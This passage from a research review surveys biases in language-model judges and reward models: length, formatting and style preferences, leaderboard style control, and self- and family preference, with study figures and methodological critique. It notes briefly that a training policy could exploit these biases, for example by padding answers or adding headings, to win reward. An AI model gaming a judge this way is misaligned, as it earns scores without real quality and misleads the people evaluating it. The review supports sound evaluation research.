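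Other recent work on model-written answers suggests that some of the same judges prefer longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, and Llama 3.3-70B by 9.9. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about two points less than people did. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied medical answers, controlling for the question, the judge, the answer's position and the model that wrote it. An answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on one set of questions and up to three places higher on a set of conversations. Because the analysis controlled for the model that wrote each answer, the effect can't be explained by better models writing more. But a longer answer from the same model may well contain more medical information, so the effect may not all be bias.

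Zarei and colleagues avoided the problem by making the summaries about the same length. A program sent each summary back for rewriting until it met their length limit. The longer summary's share of wins then fell from 74% to 57%. The correlation between length and verdict fell only to +0.16, although the average gap was now about one word. A one-word difference can hardly affect a judge's verdict, so something correlated with length, such as which model wrote the summary, must account for part of both correlations.

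### Judges that penalise padding

The most recent judges seem to penalize padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* with 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They padded the less clear answer in one test and the clearer answer in another, and told the judges to ignore length. A judge that penalizes padding will look accurate when the less clear answer is padded, so only padding the clearer answer can expose the penalty. The older benchmark they built on had not included that case.

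Lukassen and colleagues found that all five 2026 judges they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, penalised padding on the better answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tested for comparison, still rewarded padding. They count an effect as a bias only if it changes at least 5 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt does, after allowing for sampling error.

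Part of the penalty may be justified. The better answer was better because it was clearer, and padding can make an answer less clear. A judge that switches to the other answer after the padding is added may be ignoring length, as instructed, and penalizing the loss of clarity.

How often a judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one should not depend on the correct answer's length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477. An older model, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, did no better than chance with answers of normal length but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct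 one was padded.

The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the older model also differs in its architecture and its other training data. The study does not include the same model trained with and without the curation. There is even less evidence for the commercial judges, because their developers have not published the training data.

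The reversal is also incomplete. One of the newer models, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama, still tended to give longer answers higher rewards on RewardBench 2, a general test set. The rank correlation between length and reward was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model. A model can therefore penalise padding in a mathematics answer and still favour length elsewhere, where longer answers may be more complete.

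Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of bias with one adjustment. They averaged the model's internal activations over padded correct answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. They then removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated its reward. This narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers and, in the older model, cut the correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

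Current judges do not share a length bias. Llama 3.3-70B and the Gemini 2.5 models clearly reward padding, while the judges released in 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalise it. A policy that learned to pad its answers for the first group would probably lose points with the second. Longer answers still tend to win when the extra length adds content, and no study has yet measured how much of that advantage is undeserved.

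## Style over substance

A judge has a style bias when it prefers an answer for its presentation even though the content is no better. Style features fall into three groups. Formatting covers headings, bold type and lists. Tone covers confidence, warmth and praise of the answer's own quality, such as "This is a complete and accurate answer." Signs of authority include citations, technical wording and polished English. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests tone and polish on research papers. A language model rewrites each paper in English typical of native or non-native writers, or in more or less confident language, and language-model reviewers then assess the versions.

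A judge with a weak style bias uses style to choose between equally good answers, for example by scoring the same words higher when they have a bold heading. If the bias is strong, style outweighs correctness. When the question is at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest, such a judge prefers a confident, well-formatted "Water boils at 100 °C" to a plain "about 70 °C", which is correct. In training, a policy can exploit a weak bias by adding headings to correct answers, but a judge with a strong bias also rewards the policy for wrong answers.

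### The same content in markdown and in prose

Formatting produced the largest bias in Soumik's audit, which tested for it with 50 pairs of markdown and plain-prose answers. A score of +1 means the judge always chose markdown, and −1 means it always chose prose.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Factual questions | Following instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
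| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

GPT-4o leaned towards markdown on factual questions and towards prose in creative writing, so it looks almost neutral overall. Each topic score comes from only ten questions, so small differences between topics mean little. Still, all five judges had their lowest score in creative writing.

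That pattern supports the objection that formatting can improve an answer, since numbered steps suit a calculation better than they suit a story. Soumik accepts that judges may be responding to readability in technical answers, and checked this with the small human study described earlier. One reader chose markdown in 63% of the 30 pairs and the other in 50%, or 57% overall. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

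Llama's preference is stronger than its figure suggests, because it called some pairs ties and chose prose in only 3%. The human readers declared no ties. On the scale used in the table, Llama scored +0.70 on this sample and the readers scored +0.13.

The sample is small, so the human figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Even at the top of that range, 70%, people would have chosen markdown much less often than either Gemini model did. The two readers agreed on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would give, so neither version was clearly easier to read.

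The choice of readers is a bigger problem than the margin of error. Soumik was one of them, and shuffling the answers could not hide which version had the headings. The readers also saw rendered formatting, while a language model normally receives the raw markdown symbols. The study does not break down the human results by topic, so it is unclear whether people would share the judges' near-total preference for markdown in mathematics. The study gives fair evidence that four of the judges overvalue formatting, but a poor estimate of how much.

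Swapping the order of the answers hardly changes this bias, because the formatting moves with the answer. Asking the judge to reason step by step helped more, cutting the score from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude, but most of the preference remained.

### Style against correctness

The claim that language-model judges can favor style over correctness dates from the first such judges. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited by hand the answers that did not follow instructions. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were correct but written in a learner's English. For a question about stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. A correct but ungrammatical answer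 began "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly".

GPT-4, Claude 1 and paid online workers compared each pair of answers in both orders. Twenty people with at least a master's degree, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The results are chess-style Elo ratings, in which a higher number means more wins.

| Answer of about 100 words | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Experts | Online workers |
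|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1320 | 1162 | 1091 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1213 | 1126 | 1138 | 1041 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 771 | 904 | 1108 | 1015 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1206 | 1182 | 1024 | 1032 |
| Several major factual errors | 861 | 979 | 892 | 1025 |

Both models rated answers with major factual errors above correct answers with bad grammar. GPT-4 rated the false answers 90 points higher, which corresponds to preferring them about 63% of the time if a tie counts as half a win. The experts rated the correct answers higher, by a gap that corresponds to preferring them about 78% of the time.

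This style bias is strong but narrow. GPT-4 rated the correct, well-written answers highest, and it rated correct answers with spelling mistakes far above answers with major factual errors. Broken grammar was the only flaw it penalized more than major errors, and grammar that bad can be a real fault because it makes an answer harder to understand.

When Wu and Aji had GPT-4 judge accuracy, helpfulness and language in three separate prompts, the ungrammatical answers received an accuracy rating of 1018, and those with major factual errors received 794. GPT-4 could therefore detect the errors, but it gave language more weight in its overall verdict. The original prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail as criteria and did not mention grammar.

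In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues found a similar imbalance on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They made several altered versions of the answers from their top-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then judged each version against the same GPT-4 answers.

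| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

Rewriting the answers in an unpleasant, sarcastic tone lowered the model's score about seven times as much as putting a false statement in each one. But the sarcastic rewrite affected every sentence, while the factual edit changed only one claim, which GPT-4o-mini may not have detected. Many users would also consider an obnoxious answer a bad one. A better test for a strong bias would have compared the false answer directly with the sarcastic one.

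Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall preference. Across the models compared, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, against 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. They conclude that judges give style the most weight. But it is hard to infer causation from a correlation that close to 1, because the same judge produced both ratings and may have given a high style rating to whichever answer it already preferred. The models also ranged from a very small one with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT-4, and models that different tend to differ on every criterion.

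Later judges do better when the worse answer is more attractive, as it often is in LLMBar, but they still make many errors. Soumik tested the same five judges on 200 LLMBar pairs. With a basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the correct label on 83.5% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 74.0%, GPT-4o on 73.4% and Llama 3.3-70B on 66.5%. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy to 87.0% but did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

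Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the strongest preference for markdown and the highest accuracy on LLMBar. GPT-4o was nearly neutral on markdown overall but made more errors on LLMBar. A weak preference for markdown is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge is biased by other aspects of style. However, LLMBar doesn't isolate style, and some of the errors must come from judges that failed to see why the better answer was better.

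### Scientific ideas in fifteen versions

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate those two kinds of failure. They took 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and used DeepSeek-V3 to produce 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding words, a grand vision, confident claims or an emphasis on novelty. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information. The rest combined changes, for example by presenting a flawed idea in confident language.

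Each judge scored the versions one at a time for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. It did so without any literature, with papers from the same field, and with papers retrieved for that particular idea. Ji and colleagues report three measures. The Style Bias Index is how much scores change when only the style does:

style bias index = average of |(styled score − plain score) − (paraphrase score − plain score)|

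The plain score cancels out, so the index is just the average gap between the styled version's score and the paraphrase's. The Substance Recognition Rate is how often the judge gives a higher score to the version with better substance. The Adversarial Win Rate is how often it scores a good idea in plain language above a poor one in persuasive language. These are the results for the four general-purpose judges, averaged over the three literature settings:

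| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 80% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 62% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 46% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 14% | 12% |
| Average | 0.57 | 50% | 55% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that judges are both sensitive to style and weak at recognising substance, but the second claim has better support. If persuasive language had misled the judges, they should have done worse when the poor idea had it. They instead picked the better idea slightly more often, averaging 55% against a recognition rate of 50%. The comparison is rough, because the recognition rate also includes pairs in which one version adds information to an already sound idea, but it gives no sign that persuasive language was the main problem.

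Ties make the failures harder to interpret. Both rates require a strictly higher score for the better idea, so a judge that scores both ideas equally fails even though it didn't prefer the persuasive one. When given papers from the same field, OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to review papers, scored 0% on both rates and had a Style Bias Index of only 0.08. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the judge giving nearly everything the same score.

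The Style Bias Index ignores the direction of each score change, so it counts random variation as bias and does not show whether grand language raised scores or lowered them. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.19 points on average, but some of that change may be legitimate because a rewrite can make an idea clearer or more obscure. Human annotators found that most of the sampled rewrites kept their scientific content, but they judged the quality unchanged in only 82.5% of cases for the version that combined a grand vision, claims of novelty and practical promises.

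Style affected which ideas a judge would select. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in a given style and compared the result with the plain ranking, 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty changed. Some of this may be noise, but the result matters to anyone who uses a judge to choose which ideas to fund or test.

Telling judges to consider the influence of style hardly helped, raising the average Adversarial Win Rate from 55% to 57%. A small model trained to describe each text's style and warn the judge not to reward it raised the rate to 90% and the Substance Recognition Rate from 50% to 76%. The Style Bias Index fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, so most of the benefit came from better recognition of substance. The gain may be smaller on kinds of persuasive writing that the small model was not trained on.

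### Style control on leaderboards

Leaderboards face the same problem with human voters, and their usual remedy is a statistical correction called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for Chatbot Arena, which the LMSYS research group then ran. The site ranks models with a Bradley-Terry model, a regression that estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. Style control adds terms for style:

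P(A wins) = logistic[(βA − βB) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄]

The β values are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and its γ is how much that feature affects votes. The four features are length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total and then normalises it, so a gap of 20 tokens matters more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates all the β and γ values together, and the leaderboard ranks models by β alone. The method resembles AlpacaEval's length correction, except that every model shares the same γ values.

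The correction dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. The small effect of formatting fits the finding that Soumik's two readers were nearly indifferent to it, although Arena's voters compared ordinary answers rather than matched pairs.

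The coefficients depend on which features are in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists included part of the effect of length. The same can happen with any feature nobody thought to include. If voters like a warm tone, and warm answers also use more bold type, the regression will attribute part of the effect of tone to bold type and the rest to the model's strength.

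The original list of controls did not include tone. Arena, as the site is now called, later added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer, as rated by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Very positive answers had won 64% of comparisons with neutral ones. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Controlling only for length and markdown had left part of the Llama version's advantage in place. Arena had already disclosed, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

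Arena has kept extending the list as it notices new effects. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 Arena found two more biases in votes from conversations that began with a single model. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias. The corrections do not always suit a new setting. In August 2025 Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes there differently from votes in ordinary chat.

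Like AlpacaEval's length correction, style control can overcorrect. It can discount a useful list along with a decorative one. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. It proposed randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

In July 2026 Arena began to measure errors directly. Its new ranking combines human votes with Arena's own checks of factual claims, which have a default weight of 25%. Automated search agents had checked over two million claims by the launch. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate on average. This shows that votes are a poor measure of factual accuracy, though it doesn't prove that style won the votes, since people may also prefer an answer because it is more useful.

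These votes also affect automated judging. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, later that month Arena launched AutoEvals, which ranks models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. Unless the training corrects for style, those reward models could learn the voters' preferences in style as well as content.

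## Self-preference and family preference

A judge has a self-preference when it favours its own answers more than their quality justifies. A family preference is the same tendency towards other models from the judge's developer or lineage. Favouring its own answers doesn't by itself show that a judge is biased, because a strong model's answers are often better than the alternatives.

Suppose a strong model and a weak one answer the same 100 questions, and the strong model's answer is better on 80 of them. If the strong model judges all the pairs and chooses itself 80 times, it may have no self-preference. If the weak model judges them and chooses itself 35 times, it has done so 15 more times than it should have. Comparing only the raw win rates, 80% and 35%, would make the strong model look like the biased one. Much of the research since 2024 has tried to separate self-preference from real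 differences in quality, and the apparent self-preference has shrunk as the methods have improved.

### Do judges recognise their own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, examined whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked it to pick the better summary in one test and its own in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

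The researchers had no human ratings of quality but still found signs of self-preference. If two models judge the same pairs of outputs by the same standard, the shares of preference they give their own outputs should add up to 1. The total was above 1 for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair was favouring itself, though the total does not show which.

Panickssery and colleagues tested the link between self-preference and self-recognition by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Both were over 90% accurate after 500 examples, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition across all the trained versions. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, followed the same linear trend. But the training also made the models more confident in their pairwise verdicts generally, which could raise both measures without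 either causing the other.

In another test, the prompt named the source of each summary, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labelled with its own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset. The XSUM result shows that a name in the prompt can influence a judge, but not that a judge recognises its own unlabelled text and favours it for that reason.

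### Questions with known answers

One way to separate quality from bias is to use questions that have a right answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and coding tasks. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured bias using only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

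The more accurate models chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. However, this measure overstates how well strong models judge, because a model that had the correct answer in 95% of the pairs would be right 95% of the time if it always chose its own answer.

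When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against a correct one, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on MMLU. Larger models gave fewer wrong answers, but tended to choose their own wrong answers more often than smaller models did.

### Outside judges as a baseline

Open-ended questions have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore used the combined verdicts of three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which they call gold judgments:

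self-preference = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the outside judges give them

On questions from AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0% and the outside judges gave them 54.5%. By the outside judges' standard, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points, even though it rated its own answers higher than Llama did, and Llama overrated itself by 4.5.

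Small models seemed much more biased, but their high scores may only mean that they cannot judge. When paired with Llama 3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored +41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored +2.1. If a weak model deserves to win 5% of its comparisons but chooses at random, it will pick itself about 50% of the time and score +45 without favouring either model.

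The gold judgments are also imperfect. They matched human verdicts on 74 of 100 pairs, a kappa of about 0.43 by the formula given earlier. But the measure depends only on overall win rates, which were closer, at 66% from the outside judges and 63% from people.

Larger models look worse in one study and better in the other because the two studies count different things. Suppose a strong model should win 90 of 100 comparisons. It wrongly chooses its own answer in 8 of the 10 it should lose, and wrongly rejects its own answer in 8 of the 90 it should win. Chen, Wei and colleagues would report that it chose its own worse answer 80% of the time. *Beyond the Surface* would give it a score of zero, because the two sets of errors cancel out.

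### Comparison with equally bad answers

Neither correction explains why a judge chooses its own answer when the other is better. A model that gets a problem wrong may be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, whoever wrote them. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took pairs in which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. If the judge errs only because the question is hard, it should choose the replacement about as often as it chose its own answer.

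They applied this control to four earlier studies, including the three described above, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost their statistical significance. The average conceals large differences:

| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Probability of choosing another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
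|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, coding | 15.3% | 14.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

(The third column is the second minus the fourth.)

On news summaries, which the 2024 study used, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points more likely to choose the worse summary when another model had written it than when they had written it themselves. A reversal that large is suspicious because the replacements may usually have been better than the judge's own summaries, even though both lost to a third. In that case, the control would hide real self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues checked this across judges and datasets, and found that the judges'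 win rates were close to those of the models that supplied the replacements. That makes a general mismatch unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out for the summaries, where each result rests on 59 to 173 examples and GPT-5 decided which summary was worse.

The control could also remove too much if some of the replacements came from the judge's own family, or from models trained on similar data, because the judge might favour those too.

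Still, most of what earlier studies measured as self-preference seems to be poor judgment on hard questions. The larger Qwen2.5 models are an exception, with differences of 13 to 19 points on MMLU. The control also weakens the case for having judges reason step by step before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. With the control, the benefit was inconsistent, and the Qwen models tended to show more self-preference when they reasoned this way.

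### Measuring family preference

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for family preference alone, so no judge saw an answer it had written. It used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, each in a large and a small version. A judge from each of the four families compared all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Each family met the same opponents before the same judges, so its "support" (its average share of wins, counting a tie as half a win) is comparable across judges.

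The obvious way to find a biased judge is to take its support for its own family and subtract its average support for the other three. This repeats the error in the example of the strong and weak models. A Qwen judge will score highly if Qwen's answers are simply better, and across the four families the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of each family's answers. Awuni and colleagues show why by dividing support into parts:

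support = 50% + strength of the family's answers + extra support from this particular judge

With four families, the difference between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its average support for the other families' answers is 4/3 × (strength + extra support). Comparing different judges on the same family's answers removes the effect of strength. Qwen's answers are equally strong whoever judges them, so the difference between a Qwen judge's support for them and the other judges' average support is 4/3 × extra support.

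| Family | Obvious measure (points) | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Corrected lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | +5.7 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +16.0 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.4 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | +5.6 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 |

Qwen and Yi have the same corrected lift, even though Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi unbiased before the correction. All four lifts are statistically significant, and they average 6.7 points. A second run with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave an average of 6.6 points, although only Gemma's and Yi's lifts were clearly above zero on their own.

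A judge might favour answers from its own model family because they have qualities it values. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had two human annotators compare answers without knowing their source, then added the verdicts on which both agreed to a regression covering 248 pairs. The family effect didn't shrink (its coefficient was 0.370 before the verdicts were added and 0.382 after). The annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they saw, so they may have missed small differences in quality.

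The lift is relative, so it could reflect a Gemma judge favouring Gemma, the other judges disfavouring it, or both. It may also be too low, because the judges reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped, and every reversal counted as a tie. The average lift on the remaining pairs was 21.1 points, but this is not a corrected estimate, because those pairs come disproportionately from the judges that reversed less often.

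The average lift is only a few points, but that can matter on a leaderboard. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten, although AlpacaEval's win rates and this measure of support are different quantities. The four families date from 2024, and the study included no closed models.

### Rubrics with checkable criteria

Grading by rubric ought to leave less room for favouritism than an overall verdict does. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve judges on criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and in LiveCodeBench each criterion is whether a piece of code passes a particular test. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated how often the judge wrongly passed it:

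self-preference ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own answers / average false-positive rate on unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to both. A third benchmark, HealthBench, grades medical conversations against criteria that are often subjective. It has no answer key, so the majority verdict of five judges served as the standard.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
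|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only those of Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were statistically significant. The evidence from code is stronger, and GPT-5's ratio of 20 stands out. That ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 wrongly passed few of the failures by unrelated models. It must have passed at most 5% of them, since it cannot wrongly pass more than 100% of its own.

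GPT-5's failures may also be subtler than other models' and so harder to catch. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, on tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Roytburg and colleagues used a similar control, but here a large effect remains after applying it.

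The effect was weaker with rubrics than in pairwise comparisons, and its direction varied by judge. On HealthBench, both Llama 4 judges graded their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models. Adjusted for its general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma 3 model gave itself 10.9. These figures may be too low because every judge's family had a vote in setting the standard. When Pombal and colleagues excluded GPT-5's family from the vote, its ratio rose from 1.54 to about 1.7. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

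Less is known about the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, whose work includes graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. If one of them, as a judge, preferred its own output to human work that met the standard, superior quality could not explain the preference. But a comparison with human work can't show whether the model prefers its own output, prefers model-written output in general, or can't see why the human work is better. The 2024 study leaves the same question open, because its three models showed their strongest self-preference against summaries written by people.

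### Four possible explanations

Researchers have proposed several causes for what remains after the corrections, and more than one may be at work.

There is some evidence beyond the 2024 study that judges favour their own outputs because they recognise them. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. But a judge may be more likely to claim code that it rates as correct, and it would then pass that code for the same reason. Recognition also does not easily explain family preference, unless a judge mistakes a related model's output for its own.

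A judge can find a text familiar without recognizing its source. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token of a text, and according to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), judges tend to treat text they find probable as good. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave the tokens of their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families. Belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before the researchers adjusted for this difference, and by about 12% afterwards. The underlying coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This drop does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, since something else, such as a shared idea of what a good answer contains, could make the same answers both more predictable and more highly rated.

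Tests on style provide similar evidence. In *Beyond the Surface*, the self-preference of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in one attractive style. But rewriting removes clues to authorship as well as familiar phrasing, so the same drop would also be expected if the judge favored answers it recognized as its own.

The strongest evidence against familiarity as the explanation for self-preference comes from code, where Pombal and colleagues found a ratio of 1.48 even among the outputs that judges found most predictable. The equivalent ratio on HealthBench was only 1.03. Familiarity may therefore matter more for conversational answers than for programs, where the cause may be something other than the wording.

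Shared blind spots are a good candidate explanation for the remaining self-preference on code. To grade an answer, a judge has to work out at least part of the solution, and a model that made a mistake while writing a program may well repeat it while checking. It would then pass its own faulty code but catch a different fault in another model's, even if it didn't favour its own work. Requiring both models to fail the same test does not remove this effect, because they can fail it for different reasons. Roytburg and colleagues also ran a check using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent with their main ones, though less precise. Blind spots therefore probably do not explain all of the remaining self-preference on questions with short answers, but no one has run the equivalent test on code.

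The last explanation concerns training data. Developers often train one model on text that another has written. If the model that wrote the text is later used as a judge, it may favour the model trained on it, a bias that researchers call preference leakage. Pombal and colleagues cite a study that found this bias. A developer's name is therefore an unreliable guide to which models are related to a judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied a related case by training Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. The two models' self-preference scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that their developers had trained on different data. Training on the same data probably reduced self-preference by making the two models' answers more alike.

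Leakage may therefore be one way text becomes familiar to a judge, and the leakage and familiarity explanations would make many of the same predictions. To separate them from recognition, researchers would need to change how predictable an answer is to the judge while keeping its quality and author the same, and nobody has yet reported such an experiment.

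## Whether one judge's biases hold across prompts, tasks and languages

A judge's bias can be consistent in three ways. Its direction can stay the same, so that a judge that favours longer answers on one task also favours them on another. Its size can stay the same, so that the preference is about equally strong on both tasks. Its rank among judges can also stay the same, so that the judge with the strongest preference on one task also has the strongest on another.

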